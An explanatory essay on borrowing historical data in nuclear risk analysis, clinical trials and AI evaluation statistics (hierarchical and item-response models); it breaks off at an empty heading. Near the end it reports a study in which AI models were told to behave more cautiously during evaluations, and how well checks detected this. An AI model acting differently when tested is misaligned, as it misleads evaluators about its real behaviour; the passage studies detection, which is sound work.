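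Core damage accidents differ from pump failures mainly in what follows them. A mechanic usually repairs a failed pump and returns it to service, and pumps of that type elsewhere keep running as before. A core damage accident permanently closes the reactor and changes the rules for all the others. Pump failures are also common enough for analysts to test for a trend and discard old data, as the Idaho laboratory did by using records from 2006 to 2020. If analysts discarded the data from before 1980, they would have no core damage accidents in the United States to count.

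Pumps of one type also do much the same job at every plant, whereas an accident depends on how a particular plant's equipment, site and staff combine. Apostolakis notes that the main contributors to risk differed even between sister units at the Indian Point plant in New York. Analysts can account for such differences in a PRA while using pump data from the whole industry. The pump failure rates may then be well founded, but the total risk estimate will still omit the risk from any accident scenario the analysts left out.

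## Historical controls in clinical trials, 1976 to 2026

Medical statisticians also have to decide whether old records still apply, but they can collect new data alongside the old. A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or to a control group, which receives a placebo or the usual treatment. Enrolling control patients costs money, and those patients give up the chance of a better drug. If the disease is rare, there may be too few patients to fill the group. Earlier trials have often given the same placebo to hundreds of people. *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials* (2014) explains that a trial that borrows their results can devote more of its patients to the new treatment.

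Here each unit is a trial, its exposure is the number of control patients, and the response rate (the share of those patients who improve) varies between trials. Borrowing data from old controls makes the estimate more precise when they agree with the new controls. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* notes that borrowing when they disagree can bias the estimated effect, produce false positives or hide a real benefit.

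### Pocock's conditions, 1976

The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed combining old control patients with a smaller group of new ones, provided the old group met six conditions. Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting*, quote them in full. In short:

1. The old group received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one the new controls receive.
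2. It belonged to a recent trial with the same rules for admitting patients.
3. Both trials evaluate the treatment by the same methods.
4. Important patient characteristics have similar distributions in both groups.
5. The same organization ran the earlier trial, with largely the same investigators.
6. Nothing else suggests that the two groups' results should differ.

These conditions give researchers something concrete to check when judging whether two trials are exchangeable. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, say that historical data only occasionally meet them exactly. Harton and colleagues apply them to patients from ordinary health records, who fail the fifth condition by definition and can easily fail the third, because such records may miss from 10% to 70% of deaths.

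Even when a group passed, Pocock gave the old patients less weight than the new ones. Suppose V₁ is the sampling variance of the new control group's mean and V₀ that of the old group's. The analyst also chooses a variance S for drift, the true difference between the two groups. The old mean then gets the weight

V₁ / (V₁ + V₀ + S)

Setting S = 0 pools the old and new data completely, and a larger S gives the old data less weight. Two trials give only one observed difference for judging S, so the choice of S depends mostly on the six conditions.

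### Power priors, 2000

Ming-Hui Chen and Joseph Ibrahim replaced the drift variance with an exponent. If L(θ | D₀) is the likelihood of the old data D₀ for a response rate θ, and π(θ) is the prior before any data, the power prior is

π(θ | D₀, a) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a π(θ), with a between 0 and 1

An exponent a of 0 discards the old data, and an exponent of 1 pools them completely. For response rates, r₀ responders among n₀ old patients count as a·r₀ responders among a·n₀ patients. With a = 0.1, a thousand old patients count as a hundred.

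Harton and colleagues find the exponent easier to interpret than a drift variance, but the analyst still has to choose it before the trial and should test other values. Around 2008 two groups of statisticians proposed the normalized power prior, which gives the exponent a prior of its own and estimates it from the data:

π(θ, a | D₀) ∝ [L(θ | D₀)^a π(θ) / ∫ L(θ | D₀)^a π(θ) dθ] π(a)

A small new control group provides little information about the exponent a. Suppose 127 of 513 old patients responded and 5 of 20 new ones do, so the rates are almost equal. The new result is only about 1.2 times as probable with a = 1, which counts all 513 old patients fully, as with a = 0.084, which gives them the weight of 43 patients.

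Both versions discount every old patient equally. Harton and colleagues instead use characteristics such as age to estimate each patient's chance of having been in the new trial, and give more weight to those who resemble the trial's patients. This method requires only conditional exchangeability, but it cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

### The meta-analytic-predictive prior, 2010

With several past trials, the analyst can estimate the discount from how much their control groups differed. Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed this in *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials*, under the name meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior. It is the predictive distribution for a new unit in a hierarchical model. For response rates, the model usually describes the log-odds θⱼ of each trial's control response, with θ* for the new trial:

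θ₁, …, θ_J, θ* ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The analyst puts hyperpriors on μ and τ, fits the model to the J past trials and uses the resulting distribution of θ* as the new control group's prior. This is Kaplan's first stage with patients in place of pump-years. Weber, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* that analysing the old and new trials together gives exactly the same posterior as analysing them in sequence. The same is true of Kaplan's two stages. They also warn that the choice of hyperprior for τ is crucial with fewer than five past trials. Small fleets of plants had the same problem.

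Statisticians measure the strength of such a prior by its effective sample size, the number of new patients who would provide as much information. Neuenschwander and colleagues show that this cannot exceed the ratio of the variance between patients to the variance between trials, τ², however many patients the earlier trials had. On the log-odds scale, the variance between patients is about 1/[p(1 − p)], or 5.3 for a response rate p of 25%, so the cap is 5.3/τ².

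| Spread between trials, τ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new patients the prior can replace | 533 | 59 | 21 |

For pumps, the β of a gamma population sets the same kind of cap.

### A trial with six placebo patients

The Swiss drug company Novartis used a MAP prior in a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Baeten, Baraliakos and colleagues (2013), in *Anti-interleukin-17A monoclonal antibody secukinumab in treatment of ankylosing spondylitis*, report that the trial assigned 24 patients to the drug and only six to placebo. Patients counted as responders if their symptoms had improved by at least 20% on a standard scale after six weeks.

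The placebo prior came from eight earlier trials with 533 patients, although the data that Weber and colleagues print add up to 127 responders among 513 patients. The trials' response rates ranged from 12% (9 of 78) to 37% (19 of 51). The prior was Beta(11, 32), equivalent to data from 43 patients, so the hierarchical model reduced the weight of the old data by a factor of about 12. A power prior with an exponent of 0.084 would have been almost identical, but the analyst would have had to guess the exponent.

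The trial would count as a success if the posterior probability that the drug had a higher response rate than placebo was at least 95%. In the final analysis, 14 of 23 patients on the drug responded, as did one of six on placebo. The posterior mean response rate was (11 + 1)/(43 + 6) = 24.5% for placebo and 59.2% for the drug, and the probability that the drug was better was 99.8%.

The next table compares that analysis with one that uses a flat Beta(1, 1) prior for placebo and so ignores the eight trials. The second row shows what would have happened with one more placebo responder.

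| Placebo responders | With the eight trials | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 (observed) | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| 2 of 6 | 99.7% | 86.7% |

The trial would have succeeded even without the old data, but its success would then have depended on a single patient's result. Three of the six placebo patients had dropped out before week six and counted as non-responders, which further weakens the evidence from the new control group. With the old data included, about seven-eighths of the evidence about placebo came from people outside the trial.

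The effective sample size of a MAP prior depends on the method used to calculate it. Weber (2026), in *Getting started with RBesT (binary)*, refits the eight trials and gets a slightly different MAP prior, with a mean of 25.5% and a 95% interval from 11% to 46%. Three standard methods give effective sample sizes of 24, 38 and 95 patients for this prior, and Weber considers 38 the most realistic.

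### Adding a vague component, 2014

A beta prior always compromises between old and new data, even when they clearly conflict. If 60 of 100 new placebo patients had responded, the Beta(11, 32) prior would still have pulled the estimate down to 50%. MAP priors usually have heavier tails than a single beta and so give way sooner. Heinz Schmidli and colleagues made them give way faster by adding a vague distribution:

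robust prior = (1 − w) × MAP prior + w × vague prior

Weber and colleagues interpret w as the prior probability that the old trials are not relevant to the new one. The updating works as it did for the mixture of ordinary and deviant plants. If f_MAP and f_V are the probabilities of the new control data under the two components, the weight on the vague one becomes

w′ = w f_V / [w f_V + (1 − w) f_MAP]

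an expression that *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives for the general case.

As an example, take Beta(11, 32) as the informative component, Beta(1, 1) as the vague one and w = 0.2. The new trial has 20 control patients. Under the vague component, every number of responders from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so f_V is always 1/21, or 0.048. If five patients respond, f_MAP is 0.167 and the new weight on the vague component is

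(0.2 × 0.048) / (0.2 × 0.048 + 0.8 × 0.167) = 0.067

If 12 respond, f_MAP is only 0.0043 and the vague component's weight rises to 0.73.

| New responders | Observed rate | Weight on vague part | Estimate, informative part only | Estimate, robust prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 14% | 30% | 32% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 35% | 33% | 39% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 73% | 37% | 53% |
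| 14 of 20 | 70% | 96% | 40% | 67% |

The robust prior works well when the old and new data agree or conflict grossly, and worst when the conflict is moderate. If eight of the twenty patients respond, the observed rate is 15 percentage points above the old one, yet the weight on the vague component falls from 20% to 14% and the estimate stays close to the old data. Twenty patients are too few to distinguish drift of that size from chance.

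Conflict with the historical data is even harder to detect in smaller control groups. If three of six new patients respond, the weight on the vague component stays at 20%, compared with 35% when ten of 20 respond. Borrowing is most attractive when the new control group is small, but that is also when a mistake in borrowing is hardest to detect from the new data.

Robustness also costs some of the gain. Weber calculates how large an improvement over placebo the secukinumab design could detect with 80% probability.

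| Drug and placebo patients | Placebo prior | Detectable improvement, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 and 6 | Flat | 53 |
| 24 and 24 | Flat | 34 |
| 24 and 6 | MAP | 30 |
| 24 and 6 | MAP with 20% vague component | 37 |

With the robust prior, a trial with six placebo patients performs nearly as well as one with 24 that borrows no historical data. The vague component reduces the effective sample size from 38 to 27.

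*Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach* calls the robust MAP prior the de facto standard in practice. For normally distributed measurements, *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that the updated weights depend on the vague component's centre and variance as well as on w. Suppose the new control mean lies three standard deviations from the value the old trials predict, and w is again 0.2. If the vague component's predictions are ten times as spread out as the informative one's, its weight rises to 68%. If they are a thousand times as spread out, its weight falls to 2%, because a distribution that wide gives very little probability to any particular result. An analyst who makes the vague component extremely wide to be safe therefore relies almost completely on the old data.

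Statisticians have proposed many other ways to set the discount. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes elastic priors, which widen the informative prior according to a measure of how well the old and new data agree, and a method that chooses w using the smallest difference doctors would care about. All of these methods must estimate agreement from the same few new patients.

### Drift and false positives

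Suppose secukinumab had no effect, so that drug and placebo patients had the same response rate. If that rate is higher than in the eight old trials, the old data make the placebo group look worse than it is and the drug look better. The next table gives the exact chance that the design with 24 drug patients and six placebo patients would then declare success. The robust version adds a Beta(1, 1) component with 20% weight to the prior.

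| True response rate in both groups | Beta(11, 32) prior | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| 40% | 23% | 13% |
| 50% | 54% | 20% |
| 60% | 83% | 24% |

When the old trials apply, borrowing keeps the false-positive rate below the 5% that the 95% criterion suggests. A placebo response of 40% would raise the false-positive rate to 23%, and one of the eight old trials had a placebo response of 37%. The robust prior roughly halves that false-positive rate and limits the effect of larger drift, but with six placebo patients it cannot bring the rate back to 5%.

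Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, simulated a wider range of designs, with four or eight past trials of 30 or 90 control patients each. They ran 10,000 simulated trials per combination of settings and gave the vague component a weight of 10%. With no systematic drift, the robust MAP prior kept the false positive rate near the nominal 2.5% when past trials varied little or moderately. With more variation (τ = 0.5), the rate exceeded 2.5% even though the old and new trials were exchangeable. As the new control response drifted further above the old one, the false positive rate rose and then fell, because the method stopped borrowing from past trials once the conflict was large enough.

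Chiam and colleagues focused mainly on how researchers choose the old trials. Suppose three past control groups had response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Leaving out the highest lowers the average from 20% to 17.5%, which makes any new drug look better. A researcher can usually justify leaving it out, for example because the trial is old or its patient population was slightly different. In the simulations, choosing trials by their results increased false positives even when all the trials were exchangeable, and the problem was worse with many small past trials than with a few large ones. Methods that check for conflict do not remove this bias, because the remaining trials agree well with each other.

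Hatswell and colleagues conclude that none of the common borrowing methods guarantees the nominal false-positive rate. A regulator who allows borrowing must therefore accept a higher rate under some amounts of drift in return for smaller control groups or more power.

### The FDA's draft guidance of 2026

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on controls from outside the trial to approve medicines long before it wrote general advice on Bayesian borrowing. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* identified 45 such approvals between 2000 and 2019 in selected fields of medicine. Four-fifths were for rare diseases. Most of the trials replaced the control group entirely with outside controls, and at least three combined old and new controls.

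One of the 45 was Lamictal XR, an epilepsy drug that its maker wanted to sell for use on its own. The maker considered a placebo group unethical and compared 223 treated patients with control groups from eight earlier trials of other epilepsy drugs. FDA staff took an advisory committee through Pocock's conditions, covering differences in region, other medication and how the trials had counted seizures. The committee voted 14 to 0 to accept the comparison.

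In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Its recommendations are not binding, and Chiam and colleagues still called it a draft in November 2026. It mainly covers trials that use Bayesian methods for their primary conclusion. If a company borrows old data, the FDA wants it to justify both the need for borrowing and the relevance of the data, and to fix its method for choosing sources before searching for them. The factors listed for relevance resemble Pocock's: similar patients and treatment conditions, the same measurements, recent data, and no important changes in care. The guidance does not require the same investigators.

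The draft covers power priors, mixture priors, hierarchical models and elastic priors without prescribing one. According to the draft, methods that borrow less when the data conflict often perform better than a fixed discount, but have more settings to justify. Companies should report the prior's effective sample size and simulate how the trial would perform under plausible amounts of conflict, including when the drug has no effect.

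The most important change is to the limit on false positives. Trials usually have to keep the one-sided rate at or below 2.5%, but the FDA says this default may not be appropriate when a trial borrows outside evidence. If the agency agrees, a company can instead base success on the posterior probability that the drug works, provided the prior accurately reflects all the outside evidence. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, interprets the draft's central message as a demand to justify Bayesian methods explicitly, not just permission to use them. The approach is reasonable for a rare disease with too few patients for an ordinary trial, but it makes the choice of prior part of the evidence for the drug. If the old trials are less relevant than the company and the agency believe, the stated probability will be wrong.

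The FDA also says that borrowing a comparison between randomized groups usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing the results of a single group. For example, a change in care that raises response rates in both arms of a trial may leave the difference between them almost unchanged.

### Pocock's conditions applied to AI evaluations

Suppose an evaluator has run a short safety test on a new AI model and wants to use earlier models' failure rates as the prior. The prompts correspond to patients, and the model with its settings corresponds to the treatment.

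The **same treatment** condition fails when the evaluator borrows data from another model. Placebo patients in old and new trials take the same inert pill, but a new model is a new treatment, more like a new drug from the same family. Only earlier tests of the same model can meet the condition, and only if they used comparable prompting and tools. A model that can search the web or retry a task may fail at a different rate than it would without those options.

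**Recent study, same admission rules.** The rule for selecting prompts is easy to keep fixed, but keeping the data recent is harder because developers can replace a model within months. A prior built from several generations of models will include some that are well out of date.

**Same evaluation.** Two tests with the same name may use different graders, and a stricter grader produces a higher failure rate from the same responses. When the grader is another AI model, updating it can unintentionally raise the failure rate in this way. An evaluator who has kept the old responses can regrade them, an option doctors don't have with patients from a trial that ended ten years ago.

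**Similar patients.** AI testing can do better than medicine here, because the evaluator can give every model exactly the same prompts. But if a new model was trained on the old prompts, it may pass them without being any safer on others.

**Same organization.** An institute that runs its own tests on every model can meet this condition. A prior that combines results different developers published about their own models does not meet it. Those developers may also have chosen which results to publish.

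**No other reason to expect a difference.** AI models almost always fail this condition. Developers train new models partly to remove the failures found in earlier ones, much as regulators changed reactors after Three Mile Island, and they also add abilities that create new ways to fail. These are reasons to expect a difference before seeing any data, but only measurement can show how large it is.

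Borrowing between models therefore usually fails the first and last conditions, and often fails the recency condition. A single careful evaluator can meet the other conditions, but a collection of published scores usually cannot.

Trials also have a concurrent randomized control group, which most AI tests lack. *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data* (2026) notes that randomly assigning new patients to the two groups keeps the comparison between them free of confounding, even if the old data turn out to be irrelevant. A test that only compares one model's failure rate with old scores lacks this protection.

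An evaluator could do something similar by running an older model alongside the new one, in random order, with the same prompts, tools and grader. If the older model used to fail on 2% of prompts and now fails on 5%, the test has changed, and the old scores need correcting before anyone borrows them. Following the FDA's reasoning about randomized comparisons, the evaluator could also borrow differences in failure rate relative to this reference model instead of raw failure rates. This control can reveal drift in the test, but it provides no evidence that the new model resembles its predecessors.

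The only direct check on that is the new model's own record, which is weak evidence when failures are rare. Suppose earlier models give a Beta(2, 198) prior, with a mean failure rate of 1%, and the evaluator adds a flat component with a weight of 20%. If the new model then passes 50 prompts without a failure, the weight on the flat component falls below 1% and the estimated failure rate is 0.8%. But a model that fails on 3% of prompts would produce the same record more than one time in five. The flat component offers almost no protection because its mean failure rate is 50%, so the record of a model three times as bad as its predecessors will usually fit the earlier data far better than it fits the flat component. With a Beta(1, 19) component, whose mean is 5%, the weight falls only to 10%. To choose such a component, the evaluator has to decide before the test how much worse than its predecessors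 a new model might plausibly be.

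## Hierarchical and item-response models of AI evaluations, 2024 to 2026

Most evaluators who fit hierarchical models to AI tests want a realistic margin of error for an AI model they have already tested, which is a more modest goal than a prior for the next one. Developers usually report the share of questions a model gets right on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), and in 2024 they seldom included a margin of error.

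### Standard errors and their limits

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. A score can then vary because another sample would have been easier or harder, and because the model might answer the same question differently next time. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

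[Var(x) + E(v)/K] / n

where x is the model's long-run score on a question and v is the variance between its answers to that question. Suppose the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of v is 1/6. Asking each question ten times instead of once then cuts the variance by 60%, while asking ten times as many questions cuts it by 90%.

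Related questions carry less information than unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. In an example with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, Miller says this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third, but the paper's formula gives a reduction of half.

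These standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which needs a large sample. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that the usual formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of zero when a model gets every question right. A model that passes all 50 safety prompts would have an estimated failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, which repeats the mistake of giving plant A a failure rate of zero. Updating a flat beta prior with those 50 passes gives a 95% interval for the failure rate from 0.05% to 7%.

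In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the standard formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the flat prior did better, partly because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution. When questions came in clusters and data were scarce, intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors also contained the true accuracy too rarely. In that simulation, each cluster's accuracy came from a beta distribution around the model's overall accuracy. Nuclear analysts use the same beta population model for failures on demand, with plants in place of clusters of questions.

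### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to several levels at once in *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Running a single task for an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out work in several steps, can cost hundreds of dollars, so they wanted a method that works with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. They argue that Miller's approach needs more data than that and has no general way to handle questions grouped into subdomains, subdomains grouped into domains, and several AI models tested on all of them.

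Their statistical model works with the log-odds of a correct answer, logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value. For AI model i, domain j and subdomain k it has these levels:

| Level | Equation |
|---|---|
| Correct answers out of n | yᵢⱼₖ ~ Binomial(nᵢⱼₖ, pᵢⱼₖ), with logit(pᵢⱼₖ) = sᵢⱼₖ |
| Subdomain | sᵢⱼₖ = dᵢⱼ + σ_sub × zᵢⱼₖ |
| Domain | dᵢⱼ = mᵢ + σ_dom × zᵢⱼ |
| AI model | mᵢ = μ + σ_mod × zᵢ |

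Each z is a separate draw from a standard normal distribution, so each σ measures how much the members of a level vary. The estimate for a subdomain with few questions moves towards its domain's average, and the estimate for a domain moves towards its AI model's average. μ has a standard normal hyperprior, and each σ has a half-normal one (a normal curve without its negative half) with scale 0.1.

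In the first use case, which has domains but no subdomains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging over all questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains because it counts them equally, a choice an evaluator could also make without a hierarchical model.

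Conventional 95% intervals would run from 44% to 50% for coding and from 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as the intervals from Luettgau and colleagues. They warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their intervals, but one standard error either side of an estimate gives only about 68% coverage.

The second use case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 coding problems, the models' 95% intervals are 34–40% and 47–53%. On BoolQ, which has 3,270 reading questions, they are 75–78% and 80–83%. With this much data, pooling hardly changes the answer, and ordinary t-tests also found differences on both benchmarks.

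When data are scarce, pooling matters more and the hyperprior has a large influence. Suppose a subdomain has 20 questions and the AI model gets half right. The sampling variance of the log-odds is 1/(20 × 0.25), or 0.2. If σ_sub is 0.1, the subdomain's own data get a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or 5%. If σ_sub is 1, the weight is 83%. The half-normal hyperprior puts 95% of its probability below 0.2, yet Claude's coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.8 on the log-odds scale. Thousands of questions were enough to override the hyperprior there, but 20 per domain probably would not have been.

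HiBayES's rule for comparing AI models can mislead when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model with 5 correct answers out of 10 has an interval from about 23% to 77%, which contains the interval of a model with 300 out of 500 (56% to 64%), but the first model could be far better or far worse. An evaluator should instead calculate the posterior distribution of the difference between the two models.

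### An agent benchmark with ten attempts per task

The third use case covers four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each model was meant to attempt each task ten times, but GPT-4.5-preview averaged fewer than five attempts per task. Two of the models, o1 and o3-mini, ran at several levels of reasoning effort, which brought the total to 11,650 attempts.

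On most tasks, the AI models either succeeded every time or failed every time. A binomial distribution with a success rate of 50% gives ten identical outcomes in ten attempts only 0.2% of the time. Luettgau and colleagues therefore let the success rate itself vary:

θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here logit(p) is the sum of effects for the AI model, difficulty level, reasoning effort and task. A small φ pushes θ towards 0 or 1. With p = 0.5 and φ = 1, there is a 35% chance that all ten attempts at a task have the same outcome. Ten attempts then give only about as much information as two independent ones, because the second attempt usually repeats the result of the first.

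This beta-binomial version fitted the data better than an ordinary binomial. Buran and Čadek found the same in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* for AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and Toolathlon (a test of tool use). The GAIA estimates suggest that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

### Which items belong together

HiBayES requires the evaluator to specify which items form a group. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the wording of the prompts and treat the number of groups as unknown. They tested two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, with four sets of adversarial prompts, running each prompt 25 times. Treating all the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

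Grouping can also shrink the apparent gap between two AI models. On one set of attacks, the raw success rates were 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. After grouping, they were 26% and 24%. Part of this change comes from giving every group equal weight, however many prompts it contains, so the two methods estimate different averages. The grouped method also pools prompts completely within each group and gives each group a separate flat prior, so data from one group do not affect the estimate for another.

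Other researchers pool data across tasks with methods similar to those used for nuclear plants. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) uses empirical Bayes to estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts at a coding task succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) nests repeated runs within instances and instances within scenarios, which separates an agent's inconsistency on one task from real differences between tasks.

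### Stable estimates and accurate ones

A 2026 follow-up to HiBayES, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, measures uncertainty with an ordinary confidence interval, two kinds of bootstrap, and a hierarchical Bayesian model. The bootstraps recalculate the score on many random resamples of the data, drawing either single items or whole clusters. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates that could suggest differences between AI models where none existed. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

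Stability is useful, but a strong prior can make estimates stable without making them more accurate. An estimate based only on the prior would be perfectly stable. A better test would be how well each method predicts new results.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use an example to argue for hierarchical models, but it also shows how easily a prior can decide a comparison. Models A and B each take three tests, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both get exactly half right on the two long tests, while on the short one A gets 100 right and B gets 115. B is truly slightly better. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, but the hierarchical interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points in B's favour.

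The hierarchical model reached the right answer because its prior already contained it. The prior mean was 50% for A and 52.5% for B, and each prior had the weight of about 4,000 questions. If both models had A's prior, B's estimated advantage would be about 0.1 points, with an interval from roughly −0.8 to 1.0.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Miller's imaginary larger set of questions is irrelevant if an evaluator only wants to know how well an AI model does on the questions in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider range of similar questions.

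In Miller's formula, Var(x) is the variance that comes from the choice of questions, and it drops out for accuracy on the benchmark itself. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 200 questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

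By repeating the questions, an evaluator can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like, but the estimate of generalized accuracy soon stops getting more precise. Two AI models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions. NIST found such pairs among the 22 AI models in its study, which used GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

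The study also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which give each question a random effect for its difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, these gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. The results also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the AI models. An evaluator who groups questions by those labels may therefore pool questions that have little in common for an AI model.

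### How item-response models compare different tests

An item-response model estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. Psychologists developed these models for human tests. The two-parameter version gives the chance that AI model m passes item j as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

Here θₘ is the AI model's ability and bⱼ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which an AI model has a 50% chance of passing the item. The discrimination, aⱼ, measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. The simpler Rasch model, which Buran and Čadek extended, gives every item the same discrimination.

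Suppose an evaluator has used earlier AI models to calibrate an easy set of safety prompts, with b = −1, and a hard set, with b = 1. All the prompts have a = 1. Model X takes only the easy set and model Y only the hard one. Each model's estimated ability is the difficulty b of its set plus the log-odds of its pass rate.

| | Prompts taken | Passed | Ability | Expected on easy set | Expected on hard set |
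|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100 easy | 80% | 0.39 | 80% | 35% |
| Model Y | 100 hard | 60% | 1.41 | 92% | 60% |

Model Y has the lower score but the higher ability. The comparison is valid only if the same earlier AI models were tested on both sets, or if some other link puts the two sets of difficulties on one scale.

It also requires both sets to measure the same ability. Suppose instead one set contains harmful requests and the other contains trick questions that invite a common falsehood, all with b = 0. Model X passes 90% of the harmful requests and 30% of the trick questions, and model Y passes 30% and 90%. If X takes only the harmful requests and Y only the trick questions, both get an ability of 2.2. If they swap tests, both get −0.85. Each time, the evaluator concludes that the models are equally safe, although they have opposite strengths.

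### Item-response models of safety tests

Safety benchmarks measure several abilities. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 AI models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. One common factor explained only 47% of the variance in ability between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

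AI models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. An average over all eight benchmarks hides this trade-off. A failure rate from one benchmark may therefore be a poor prior for the failure rate on another, even for the same AI model.

AI tests have many items but few AI models to take them, whereas human tests often have thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the effect of having few models by fitting two random halves of their AI models separately. On HarmBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors for the item parameters raised this to 76%.

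The main practical use so far is shorter tests. An item is most informative when the AI model has about an even chance of passing it, so an adaptive test chooses each new item to match the current estimate of ability. About ten such items were enough to approximate the full score on several benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that this result does not show that the full benchmark predicts safety in use, or that the same items will stay informative for future AI models.

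Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, argue that ability estimates can also separate the safest AI models, whose raw scores cluster near 100%. On a benchmark of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 AI models scored above 95%, yet their ability estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the log-odds scale, on which scores of 95.7% (43 failures) and 99.9% (one failure) already differ by 3.8. A model with one failure in 1,000 could plausibly have a true failure rate anywhere from 0.003% to 0.6%, so small differences in ability among the safest models mean little.

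All of these estimates assume that an AI model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious during an evaluation, on every item or only on some. A check for unusual patterns of passes and failures caught at least 90% of the selective cases but only 35% of the uniform ones, because a model that is cautious on every item looks like a safer model. Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases, but this check can't be used on a new model, which has no earlier estimate.

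### Removing the hierarchy

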